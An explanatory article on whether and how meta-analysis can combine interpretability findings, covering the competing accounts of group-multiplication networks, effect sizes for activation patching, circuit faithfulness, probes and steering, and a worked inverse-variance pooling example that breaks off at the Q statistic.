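# Meta-Analysis and Cumulative Evidence in Interpretability Research

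## What interpretability studies claim and why their results are hard to combine

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. These are systems of many simple numerical units, tuned on data, that underlie chatbots, image classifiers and most other current AI. Engineers choose how a network is trained, but nobody specifies the computation it learns. Researchers therefore study the trained network by recording its activations (the numbers its units produce on a given input), altering them, and proposing explanations. Most studies apply one method to one network or a handful.

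Meta-analysis is the standard way to draw a general conclusion from many small studies in medicine and psychology. Its statistical techniques combine the separate results into one estimate and measure how much they disagree. Whether interpretability research can use meta-analysis depends first on what kind of results the field produces.

### Five kinds of finding

An attribution method scores each part of an input, such as each pixel of an image or each word of a sentence, by how much it contributed to the output. It often does this by calculating how much the output would change if that part changed slightly.

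To find out whether a network encodes a property, such as the tense of a sentence, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the network's activations, and report its accuracy. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) stress this distinction when they catalogue the field's failures in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

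Activation patching tests whether part of a network causally affects its behaviour. The researcher runs the network on a clean prompt and a corrupted version of it, copies one internal activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, and measures how much this restores the correct answer. Repeating this for many components can yield a circuit, a subset of the network's components that the researcher claims carries out the behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely its behaviour matches the full network's.

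Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network, to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at any time. They then label a feature based on the inputs that activate it.

Steering adds a direction, called the steering vector, to a network's activations while it runs. Researchers often compute this vector by subtracting the average activation on examples without some trait from the average on examples with it. The finding is the resulting change in the network's behaviour.

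One study reports an accuracy, another a recovered difference between two output scores, and a third a reconstruction error, and none of these can be converted into the others. The claims also differ in strength. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that looks for the internal computations behind a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long overview of this branch by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that changing a behaviour by intervening on the network is a much weaker achievement than identifying the mechanism that produces it. Papers that do either are called mechanistic interpretability.

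### The vocabulary of combining studies

An effect size measures how large a finding is, on a scale that other studies can share. In a drug trial, it might be the difference in recovery rates between treated and untreated patients. A meta-analysis collects effect sizes from several studies, usually gives the more precise ones more weight, and calculates an average and its uncertainty. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses "meta-analysis" more loosely to include comments, critiques, negative results and replications, as part of a call for continuous reviewing. Here the term always has its statistical meaning.

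Heterogeneity is variation in the true effect from study to study, in addition to the variation caused by sampling error. If a steering vector really works better in one model than in another, collecting more data will not make the two results agree.

A replication tests a claim again with new data, models or code. A reproduction reruns the original analysis on the same data and model. Pre-registration means recording the hypotheses and analysis plan, with a date, before anyone sees the results, so that readers can later tell predictions from explanations made afterward.

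### Three accounts of the same small network

The best-known case of interpretability results that are hard to combine concerns a toy problem. In mathematics, a group is a set with a rule, subject to a few conditions, for combining any two elements into an element of the set. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards form a group called S5, in which combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Researchers train a small network to take two elements of the group and output their combination. The networks in dispute have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero.

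*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that such networks multiply matrices. The elements of any finite group can be written as matrices so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. This way of writing them is called a representation, and it is irreducible if it does not break up into smaller representations. On this account, the network turns its two inputs *a* and *b* into matrices and multiplies them in the hidden layer. It then scores each candidate answer *c* so that the true combination *ab* scores highest.

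Most of the evidence came from close study of one S5 network. Its output scores correlated at 0.77 with the predictions from one four-dimensional representation and at 0.51 with those from the "sign" representation, which records only whether a shuffle is even or odd. The two representations together accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in the scores. In the 119 neurons associated with the four-dimensional representation, the product matrix computed in the multiplication step accounted for only 11.3 per cent of the variance, and most of the rest reflected the two inputs separately. Yet deleting the product component raised the network's loss (its error on the task) from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while deleting the input terms left the loss unchanged. Chughtai and colleagues then repeated the measurements on seven groups and two architectures, with four random seeds each, and found the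 same pattern, although the representations a network learned varied from seed to seed.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt this set-up for S5 and the larger group S6 and trained their own networks. They concluded instead that the networks work by elimination, ruling out answers until only one is left. The shuffles that leave card 5 where it is form a subgroup of S5, and the shuffles that put card 5 in first place form a coset, which is a shifted copy of that subgroup. In their account, a typical neuron registers which coset each input falls in, and it fires only when the combined shuffle cannot have a particular card in a particular place.

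Stander and colleagues therefore used a different main measurement. For each neuron, they added up the variance of its input within the cosets of a subgroup, divided by the overall variance, and searched all the subgroups for the lowest ratio. A ratio near zero means that the neuron takes practically one value per coset. In 128 networks for S5 and 100 for S6, more than 99.2 per cent of neurons had a ratio below 1, and the great majority of these had a ratio below one in a million. They also tested their account with interventions. For instance, replacing ReLU with the absolute value should make each neuron a cleaner on/off switch for coset membership. When they made this change, accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell by several orders of magnitude, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

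This was also a replication attempt, with mixed results. Stander and colleagues confirmed that the output scores correlate with the representation-based predictions, but showed that counting shared cosets yields the same correlation. They found no support outside the sign representation for two of the four original lines of evidence: the table of matrices in the input weights and the multiplication in the hidden layer. Both papers passed peer review at the same conference, a year apart.

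Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained another 100 networks on S5 and found structure that both groups had missed. The weights contain small sets of vectors that a representation permutes. For the most common representation of S5, the set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A neuron whose weights come from such a set uses a single representation, as in the first paper, and is constant on cosets, as in the second. Wu and colleagues also proved the converse, that a neuron's input weights with both properties must come from such a set. The two earlier papers had described single neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together to compute the answer.

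To test explanations of the whole network, Wu and colleagues turned each one into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, bounds how far the real network can differ from it, and counts the inputs on which the idealised network favours the right answer by more than that bound. A good explanation should give a high guarantee in less time than trying every input. The coset explanation guaranteed 0 per cent accuracy on every network. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent on 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input, but close to 0 per cent on roughly half.

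A guarantee of zero is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone has to translate an informal explanation into a program, and a poor translation also gives a guarantee of zero. Wu and colleagues concede this, but they also reran the coset paper's interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not fit. They got results in the same direction as before, so the interventions were a weaker test than they had seemed.

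*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since proved that training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proved that two-layer networks acquire the representations one at a time. Both proofs replace ReLU with smoother functions and assume training on every possible input, so they support the observation about single neurons but don't settle how the disputed networks combine their neurons.

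Lan and colleagues call the first two papers partially correct but incomparable because of their methods. Wu and colleagues do not go that far, and they compared the two accounts in some detail, by logic and, where they could, by guaranteed accuracy. The original numbers are harder to combine, and an average of them would be meaningless because they are percentages of different things. One paper's headline figure is 84.8 per cent of the variance in one network's outputs, the next paper's is 99.2 per cent of the neurons in 228 networks, and the third's is 45 per cent of 100 networks.

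Pooling results within a single measure would be legitimate, but it would not settle the dispute. All 100 of Wu and colleagues' networks had both single-neuron properties, including the half that their explanation does not cover. A meta-analysis of either coset concentration or the rival property would therefore produce a nearly perfect average with hardly any heterogeneity, which readers might easily mistake for strong support for a mechanism.

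### Interpretability tasks

Barez and colleagues report that the field still lacks widely accepted standards for evaluation and that its methods often have different aims. Developers of sparse autoencoders compare them on reconstruction, sparsity and feature quality, while work on circuits emphasises coverage, faithfulness or the computation required, so improvements in the two areas are hard to compare. Even basic words such as "feature" and "concept" mean different things in different papers. Their overview proposes evaluation dimensions and says that turning them into shared benchmarks remains an open problem.

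It also describes the group dispute as a warning that careful reverse engineering can still be incomplete. Three of its authors also co-wrote the paper by Lan and colleagues, so these are hardly independent readings. However, one of its senior advisers, Stella Biderman, co-wrote the coset paper.

Méloux and colleagues offer a way to say exactly where two studies part company. They treat an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network, whose job is to answer questions about it, and they define an interpretability task by three choices:

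- the queries, meaning the questions that the explanation has to answer and how much weight each one gets;
- the allowed explanations, such as circuits, probes or sparse sets of features;
- the error measure, which scores the gap between the explanation's answer and the network's true behaviour.

For a circuit, a query might be what happens to the output when one removes everything outside the circuit, and the error measure might be the distance between the two output distributions. An explanation's overall score is its expected error over queries drawn with the chosen weights, and the best explanation is the allowed one with the lowest score. Researchers may choose the query weights, the error measure and the set of allowed explanations to suit their purposes. Once they have chosen, which explanation scores lowest is a question of fact, though several may tie. These ties are the paper's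 main concern, along with methods that find explanations in random networks.

Nobody designed the group studies with this scheme in mind, but they fit it well enough to show that they set three different tasks.

| Study | Queries | Allowed explanations | Error measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chughtai and colleagues | What do the weights, activations and outputs contain, and what breaks on deletion? | Matrix representations | Correlation, share of variance, change in loss |
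| Stander and colleagues | On which inputs does a neuron take the same value, and what breaks under intervention? | A subgroup for each neuron | Variance within cosets, change in accuracy and loss |
| Wu and colleagues | On how many inputs is the right answer certain? | Sets of vectors that a representation permutes | Guaranteed accuracy, computing time |

Méloux and colleagues propose meta-analysis in a three-sentence paragraph among their suggestions for future work. They write that meta-analytic methods could combine evidence across studies while accounting for heterogeneity in the queries, the allowed explanations and the experimental conditions. They add that standardised effect sizes, pre-registration and open sharing of computational traces (the recorded activations and outputs of a network, with or without interventions) would help knowledge accumulate, and they point to reforms in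 other fields as a model. The paragraph contains no statistical model or worked example, and it doesn't specify what a standardised effect size for a circuit or a feature would be.

It also omits the error measure from the list of things that may vary, although the measure is one of the three parts of the task. The group studies suggest that it should be included. The coset explanation of S5 networks looks almost perfect when judged by variance within cosets, but worthless when judged by guaranteed accuracy. A synthesis that recorded each study's group and explanation, but not its error measure, would show a very large disagreement between networks that are very similar.

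## Turning an interpretability result into an effect size with an error

A meta-analysis needs an effect size and its standard error from each study. The standard error measures how far the estimate would typically move if someone repeated the study on a new sample. Both require an estimand, the exact quantity the study tries to estimate. Averaging the three accounts of group networks would have been meaningless because each had a different estimand. Patching, circuit evaluation, probing and steering look more promising because many papers use each method and report the same general kind of number.

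### The effect of patching a component

A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of one) a raw score called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate patching with the clean prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in". The logit difference, LD, is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". If "patched" stands for the corrupted run after the patch, the effect is

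raw effect = LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)

normalised effect = [LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)] / [LD(clean) − LD(corrupted)]

If LD is −3 in the corrupted run, 5 in the clean run and 1 in the patched run, the raw effect is 4 and the normalised effect is 0.5. A raw effect of 4 logits may be large in one model and small in another. The normalised effect has fixed reference points, with 0 meaning that the patch did nothing and 1 meaning that it fully restored the clean behaviour.

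In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), a patching study of a language model with an unusual architecture, scores can fall below 0 or above 1, and the code includes a special rule for prompts where the denominator is exactly zero. Denominators close to zero are also a problem, because a few prompts on which the clean and corrupted runs barely differ can dominate an average of ratios. It is safer to average the numerator and denominator separately and then divide.

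Some studies measure the change in probability instead. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer logits because most patching effects add up on that scale, whereas probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and hides them elsewhere. Zhang and Nanda found that probability can also miss components that push the model away from the right answer. The effect size also depends on how the input is corrupted. In their tests of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, adding random noise to the subject of the sentence gave peak effects two to five times as high as swapping in another subject.

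Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. They call this noising, and the direction described above denoising. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two have different estimands:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

The interaction term reflects how much the component's influence depends on the state of the rest of the network. Suppose either of two components can produce the right answer alone, and the output scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Denoising one component raises the score from 0 to 1, an effect of 1. Noising that component leaves the score at 1 because the other still produces the right answer, so the effect is 0 and the interaction is −1.

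Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by both measures. On subject–verb agreement, where the clean and corrupted prompts differ by one word, the two rankings correlated at 0.996 in GPT-2 small. On a task that requires completing a date with a later year, the correlation was 0.513 in the same model and only 0.10 in the larger GPT-2 XL. A synthesis should pool the two measures only when the paired prompts are nearly identical, even though papers may call both the "indirect effect".

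### Circuit faithfulness

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, their paper on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, define the faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N as

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m is the logit difference. To calculate m(C), the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit, in the benchmark usually by overwriting those activations with ones from another input. For m(∅), the researcher ablates the whole network. A circuit that recovers none of the behaviour scores 0, and one that matches the full network scores 1.

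Other papers define faithfulness as the gap in logits between the full network and the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow the study that first described the circuit for indirect object identification, a task in which a model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". A score of 0 is perfect under this definition, but under the benchmark's definition it means that the circuit explains nothing.

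The ratio can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 26 of which belong to the indirect-object circuit. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated all 144, the logit difference fell by 3.68, but when they ablated only the 26, it fell by about 4.7. If the empty circuit is the network with every head ablated, the 118 heads outside the circuit therefore have a faithfulness of about −0.3.

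A faithfulness score also means little without the circuit's size, since a "circuit" containing the entire network scores 1 automatically. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network's connections to all of them, and calculate two areas, where k is the proportion of connections in the circuit:

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk, from k = 0 to 1

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, from k = 0 to 1

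The first, the circuit performance ratio, rewards a method for finding the components that help the network do the task. The second, the circuit–model distance (CMD), also counts components that hinder it, and its ideal value is 0. Earlier papers often mixed up these two aims. Neither area has a known best or worst attainable value in a real network, so Mueller and colleagues also scored random circuits, which had a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75 for every real model and task. The best method for each model had a CMD of 0.01 to 0.03 on indirect object identification. On difficult science questions, the best CMD for Llama-3.1 8B was 0.18.

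### Probe scores, floors and ceilings

Researchers report a probe's accuracy or, for numerical properties, its R², the share of the variance it predicts. Subtracting a control score gives a simple effect size, which for accuracy lies between −1 and 1. But depending on the control score, a gain of 0.1 may be all of the possible improvement or a small part of it.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds a second reference point. The floor is the best score obtainable from a chosen set of simple inputs, such as the letters in a place name. The ceiling is the best score obtainable from everything the network received, and the distance between them is the headroom. The effect size is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

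U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose that three studies each report an R² of 0.60:

| Study | Probe R² | Floor | Ceiling | Headroom | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

A meta-analysis of the raw scores would find perfect agreement, even though the network in study B adds little to what can be predicted from the simple inputs and the network in study C captures nearly everything the data allow. Dividing by the headroom also changes the standard errors. If each raw score has a standard error of 0.02, and the floors and ceilings are exact, the rescaled standard errors are 0.025 for A, 0.057 for B and 0.036 for C. Real floors and ceilings are estimates, which adds error, and the ratio becomes useless as the headroom approaches zero.

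Garg tested the method on small networks trained to do meta-analysis. Each network received the results of several simulated studies with their sampling variances, and had to estimate the overall effect without being told how much the true effects varied. Garg then used a probe to look for the total weight that the studies should receive. After a switch to data dominated by sampling error, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 0.78 of the distance from floor to ceiling before the switch and 0.82 after it. R² therefore fell because the data were less informative, and the network was doing about as well as before.

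The same thing happens with real data. Garg probed scGPT, a network trained on gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends on how much a gene's activity varies from cell to cell. The R² was 0.81 in one dataset and 0.57 in another, compared with floors of 0.60 and 0.13 based only on how thoroughly the laboratory had sequenced each cell. The shares recovered were close, at 57 and 52 per cent.

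Garg also calculated floors for four well-known probing studies of language models, with mixed results:

- Letter sequences in the names of places around the world predict their coordinates with an R² of 0.61, but the published probes still recovered 63 to 77 per cent of the remaining headroom. For places in New York City the floor was 0.33, and the published scores of 0.22 and 0.36 were no better than that, given its margin of error.
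- A network trained on the board game Othello supposedly represents the colour of each disc. The original linear probe was 74 per cent accurate, but simply knowing who placed each disc gives 80 per cent. When later researchers relabelled the discs as "mine" and "theirs", a linear probe reached 99 per cent, against a floor of 81.
- Probes for the truth of a statement, trained on number comparisons and tested on translations, reached 97 per cent. The floor was 49 per cent, which is chance.
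- Probes for a user's age, gender, education and social status did no better than a classifier that reads the conversation. The conversations had been written to reveal those attributes, so the result doesn't settle whether the model represents them.

The share recovered depends on which simple inputs the researcher chooses, and Garg recommends choosing them before looking at the probe scores. Shares of headroom from studies with different kinds of floor are not on the same scale. Garg could not estimate the ceiling for the language models and set it to 1, which can only understate the share.

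### Steering effects at a matched strength or cost

The simplest steering effect is again a difference in logits:

steering effect = LD(steered) − LD(unsteered)

where LD now compares an answer that shows the desired trait with one that does not. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) pairs this measure with the share of prompts on which steering backfires, which an average can hide. The effect has no fixed range, and it depends on the multiplier that the researcher applies to the steering vector.

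Using the same multiplier in every study wouldn't solve the problem. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) applied two vectors meant to suppress fabrication, each with a multiplier of −1. Perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, was 7.28 with the first vector and 48.17 with the second. The second vector also steered the model less effectively.

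An alternative is to match the studies on the behavioural effect and compare the damage. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) does this for models whose weights are stored at reduced precision. It finds the multiplier α* at which the behaviour reaches a pre-registered fraction of its extreme value in that run (50 per cent if possible, otherwise 40 or 30) and then calculates

capability cost = capability(0) − capability(α*)

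When capability is measured as accuracy, the capability loss lies between −1 and 1. One weakness is that the study measures each run against its own maximum, so half of a weak maximum counts the same as half of a strong one. The study also excludes runs in which the full-precision model loses more than 0.10 in accuracy at every candidate fraction. This makes the remaining comparisons more reliable but removes the cases where steering does the most damage.

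*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) subtracts the side effect of steering from its intended effect. Its net steering effect is the probability that a judge finds more of the target value in the steered answer, minus the same probability for values the researcher did not mean to change. A score of zero means that steering strengthened the target value and the others equally. This only works if studies agree on which side effect to subtract. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measured eleven side effects, and the ranking of the steering methods varied between them.

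The effect size also depends on which prompts enter the calculation. In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) tried to use steering to correct a model's wrong labels for sentences as literal or metaphorical. On their sentences with metaphorical nouns, Mistral-7B was right 64.5 per cent of the time before steering and Llama-3.1 70B was right 90.5 per cent of the time. A success rate for steering would therefore cover about a third of the sentences for Mistral and a tenth for Llama, and the sentences Llama got wrong are probably harder.

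### What the standard error covers

None of these effect sizes has a standard error formula that works in every study, but researchers can estimate the standard error with the bootstrap. They draw prompts at random from the original sample, with repeats allowed, until the new sample is the same size, then recalculate the effect size. After a thousand rounds, the standard deviation of the results is the estimated standard error, and the range of the middle 95 per cent is a 95 per cent confidence interval. The error bars for patching in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) come from 1,000 resamples of the source prompts.

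Resampling must keep each clean prompt with its corrupted partner, and each round must recompute the denominator of a normalised effect. The benchmark's arithmetic task uses six sentence templates for each pair of numbers, so resampling its prompts one by one would treat six wordings of the same sum as independent observations and probably underestimate the error. If the researcher used the prompts to choose the circuit, each round should also repeat that choice, since a new sample may yield a different circuit.

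Even a careful bootstrap over prompts only shows how the result would vary with other prompts of the same kind in the same model. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) makes this explicit by defining a patching score as an average over a stated population of prompt pairs and interventions, which does not include other models.

For a claim about models in general, the models are part of the sample. With M independently chosen models and n separate prompts for each, the standard error of the average effect is approximately

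SE = √[σ²(models) / M + σ²(prompts) / (M × n)]

where σ²(models) is the variance of the true effect between models, and σ²(prompts) is the variance between prompts within a model. Suppose that the corresponding standard deviations are 0.15 and 0.30. A study of one model with 5,000 prompts would report a bootstrap standard error of 0.004. As an estimate of the average effect across models, its standard error is really 0.15, and a million more prompts would hardly change that. Ten models with 100 prompts each need a fifth as many prompts in total, and have a standard error of 0.048.

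A study of a single model provides no information about how much models differ, so its small standard error is correct only if the claim is about that model. The same reasoning applies to random seeds, because retraining a network with a new seed produces a new model instance and running the old network on new prompts does not. Several models from one developer, trained on similar data, are also not fully independent.

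### A random network as the null hypothesis

A bootstrap interval can exclude chance performance even when the finding has nothing to do with what the network learned. Méloux and colleagues showed this in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* by replacing BERT's trained weights with random numbers and feeding it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. This is probably because even a random network turns different words into different activations, so a probe can detect words like "awful".

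Their remedy is to apply the same method to many randomised copies of the network and compare the scores. With B random copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

In the appendix they applied this test to three probing tasks, with 20 randomised networks for each. For sentiment, tested on 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT scored well above chance, but none was statistically distinguishable from the randomised networks, although the later layers showed an upward trend. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed, and with much smaller effects than before. For the coordinates of places, they used the small language model Pythia-160M and randomised everything except its initial word encodings. The trained model's final layers clearly beat the randomised versions.

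The failure to reject the null hypothesis for sentiment doesn't show that BERT lacks a learned representation of it, because the test used too few random copies. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the result is non-significant if even one random network matches the trained one. After a standard correction for testing BERT's twelve layers, no layer could reach significance without at least 239 random copies.

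For a meta-analysis, the average score of the random copies may be more useful than the p-value, because it can serve as a floor. This floor measures how well a probe does on an untrained network of the same design, whereas Garg's measures how well the input text alone predicts the answer. A probe may beat one floor but not the other, so a synthesis has to record which one each study used. Some studies also express the gap between the trained network's score and the random average in standard deviations of the random scores. This makes the effect look enormous whenever the random networks happen to score alike, and it is a poor scale for comparing different models.

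Méloux and colleagues themselves call eliminating such false positives "a very low bar". A finding can depend entirely on training and still be only one of many explanations that fit.

### When several explanations fit equally well

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would narrow it down to a single value. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, using networks small enough to list every candidate explanation.

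Their first example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to read the neurons as logic gates that matched the activations, giving 45,543 explanations in total. They then worked in the other direction, starting from two different algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

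They repeated the exercise with other logic gates, random seeds and network sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit-based explanation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one algorithm-based explanation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

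Some of these explanations are presumably near-duplicates, since two circuits that differ by one connection count separately. Preferring the simplest circuit did not narrow them to one either. It is uncertain how far the result applies to large language models, where nobody can list all the candidate explanations. The paper argues that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

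Pooling assumes that each study measures a definite quantity with error. If two teams find different circuits in the same network and both fit perfectly, there is no single true circuit for their results to converge on. Their disagreement is not sampling error, so more prompts will not reduce it, and it is not heterogeneity, because there is only one network. A synthesis could still pool measures of the circuits' faithfulness or overlap.

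In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues point out that a patching effect is identifiable once the researcher has fixed the model, the inputs and the intervention. The location of a mechanism is not identifiable from a large effect, because networks often contain several routes to the same output. In the earlier example of two interchangeable components, denoising attributes the entire effect to each component, while noising attributes none to either. Both measurements are correct, but neither locates the mechanism. GPT-2 small has real components of this kind, called "backup name mover" heads, which have little effect on indirect object identification until someone disables the heads that normally perform the task.

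A meta-analysis could report the average effect of patching a certain type of head across twenty models, with a valid standard error, but this would not show that the mechanism is in heads of that type.

### What the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark makes comparable

Mueller and colleagues remove many of these differences by fixing the choices in advance. Their benchmark has four tasks, a common set of models and two public leaderboards, and it does final scoring on test data that entrants cannot see. It also fixes the alternative input for each prompt. This matters because replacing "Mary" with a random name and swapping "Mary" with "John" test different abilities, even though researchers might call both indirect object identification.

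One half of the benchmark scores methods for finding circuits, using the two areas described above. The other half scores methods for locating a single step of a proposed algorithm. For example, a network adding 17 + 25 might store the carried 1 in a particular set of features. Overwriting those features with their values from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, should then change the answer from 42 to 32. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such interventions that produce the predicted output, and it runs from 0 to 1.

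With so much held constant, the difference between two methods on the same model and task can be used as an effect size. The published scores include six comparisons of sparse-autoencoder features with ordinary neurons on easy science questions and addition, in Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The autoencoder features, averaged over layers, were less accurate in all six, by 1 to 14 percentage points. These differences are on the same scale, but they come from only two models, and the results table gives no standard errors.

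Indirect object identification has a different error measure in this half of the benchmark, so its scores can't be combined with the others. The evaluation also excludes every example that the model gets wrong, so each model is scored on a different selection of examples, as in the metaphor study. GPT-2 small answers only 6 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so there is hardly any behaviour to explain.

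Later work has adopted the same scales. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that scored circuit-finding methods by the area under the faithfulness curve, where combining several methods was particularly effective. A synthesis could add such results to the original ones without converting anything, but it would be comparing methods, not the circuits they find. For example, three related methods have the same circuit–model distance of 0.01 on indirect object identification in Llama-3.1 8B, and we can't tell from that score whether they selected the same connections.

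## Pooling results and measuring how much they differ

Anyone can combine several studies by hand once they report the same kind of effect size, each with a standard error. Few interpretability results are ready for this. *Steering Under Compression*, a September 2026 preprint by Saurav Bhandari and Benjamin Wade, provides one usable set, with the same measurement and a 90 per cent interval for each of three language models. That is enough to run every formula and to see where three models are too few.

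### The accuracy cost of steering compressed models

Bhandari and Wade wanted to know whether quantizing a model, or storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory, makes steering more damaging. In each run, they computed a steering vector from pairs of positive and negative texts. They then recorded the accuracy lost on about 200 school mathematics problems at the matched strength described earlier, usually the one that gave half of the maximum change in sentiment. The effect size is

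contrast = accuracy cost (compressed model) − accuracy cost (full-precision model)

A positive contrast means that steering reduces accuracy more in the compressed model. Each model had five runs at each precision (16, 8 and 4 bits per weight), with fresh texts and problems each time. The five contrasts were then combined into one estimate per model. The sentiment results cover Qwen2.5 7B, Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Gemma-2 9B was postponed because it needed steering multipliers roughly ten times as large. At full precision, steering reduced the three models' accuracy by 0.02 to 0.05.

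Bhandari and Wade were testing for the absence of a meaningful difference. A non-significant result cannot establish that, because a small, noisy study can produce one even when a meaningful difference exists. They used an equivalence test with a margin of 0.03, or six problems in 200. The margin is the largest difference that the researcher is willing to ignore. They tested the hypothesis that the true contrast is −0.03 or lower and the hypothesis that it is +0.03 or higher, each at the 5 per cent level. Rejecting both means that the whole 90 per cent interval lies between −0.03 and +0.03. They labelled such a result Equivalent, an interval entirely above +0.03 Meaningfully Worse, and everything else Inconclusive.

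The margin is a judgement, and other researchers choose different ones. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) uses ±0.05 to test whether steering changes harmful and beneficial conformity to peers by the same amount. In a model with 32 billion parameters, the largest gap at moderate strengths was 0.07 on one set of questions, with only 56 items in the beneficial condition. That gap is too large to pass a test with a margin of 0.05, even though the paper treats the two kinds of conformity as changing together. On another set, steering pushed accuracy to nearly 100 per cent in both conditions, leaving little room for further change, so the paper does not interpret the equivalence test there.

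*Steering Under Compression* reports a pooled contrast of −0.010 for 8-bit models, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.026 to +0.007, and labels it Equivalent. For 4-bit models, the pooled contrast is −0.017, with an interval from −0.067 to +0.033, and is labelled Inconclusive. The contrast for each individual model is also Inconclusive. Bhandari and Wade call both pooled results descriptive because their pre-registered conclusion requires twelve combinations of model and behaviour, and they are still collecting the data.

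### The inverse-variance average and Q

The preprint does not show the steps that follow. These steps and every recalculated figure below are based on the rounded intervals in its results table.

Five runs leave four degrees of freedom (the independent comparisons that remain after estimating an average), so a 90 per cent interval extends 2.132 standard errors to each side of the average. For 4-bit Qwen, the interval runs from −0.016 to +0.043, so half its width is 0.0295 and the standard error is 0.0295 / 2.132 = 0.0138.

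The usual average weights each estimate *y* by the inverse of its squared standard error:

w = 1 / SE²

average = Σwy / Σw

SE(average) = 1 / √Σw

This choice of weights minimizes the error of the average, as Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*. Their chapter is part of the handbook for Cochrane reviews, the best-known series of medical meta-analyses.

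| 4-bit model | Contrast | Standard error | Weight | Share of weight | Contribution to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.014 | 0.0138 | 5,223 | 68% | 1.74 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | +0.012 | 0.0314 | 1,013 | 13% | 0.27 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.080 | 0.0260 | 1,476 | 19% | 8.47 |
| Total | | | 7,711 | 100% | 10.47 |

The weighted average is −0.004 with a standard error of 0.011. The 90 per cent interval, 1.645 standard errors to each side, runs from −0.023 to +0.014. It fits inside the margin, so 4-bit steering would have counted as Equivalent by this calculation.

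The calculation assumes that all three models have the same true contrast, and the table makes that hard to believe. The Q statistic tests the assumption:

Q = Σw(y − average)²

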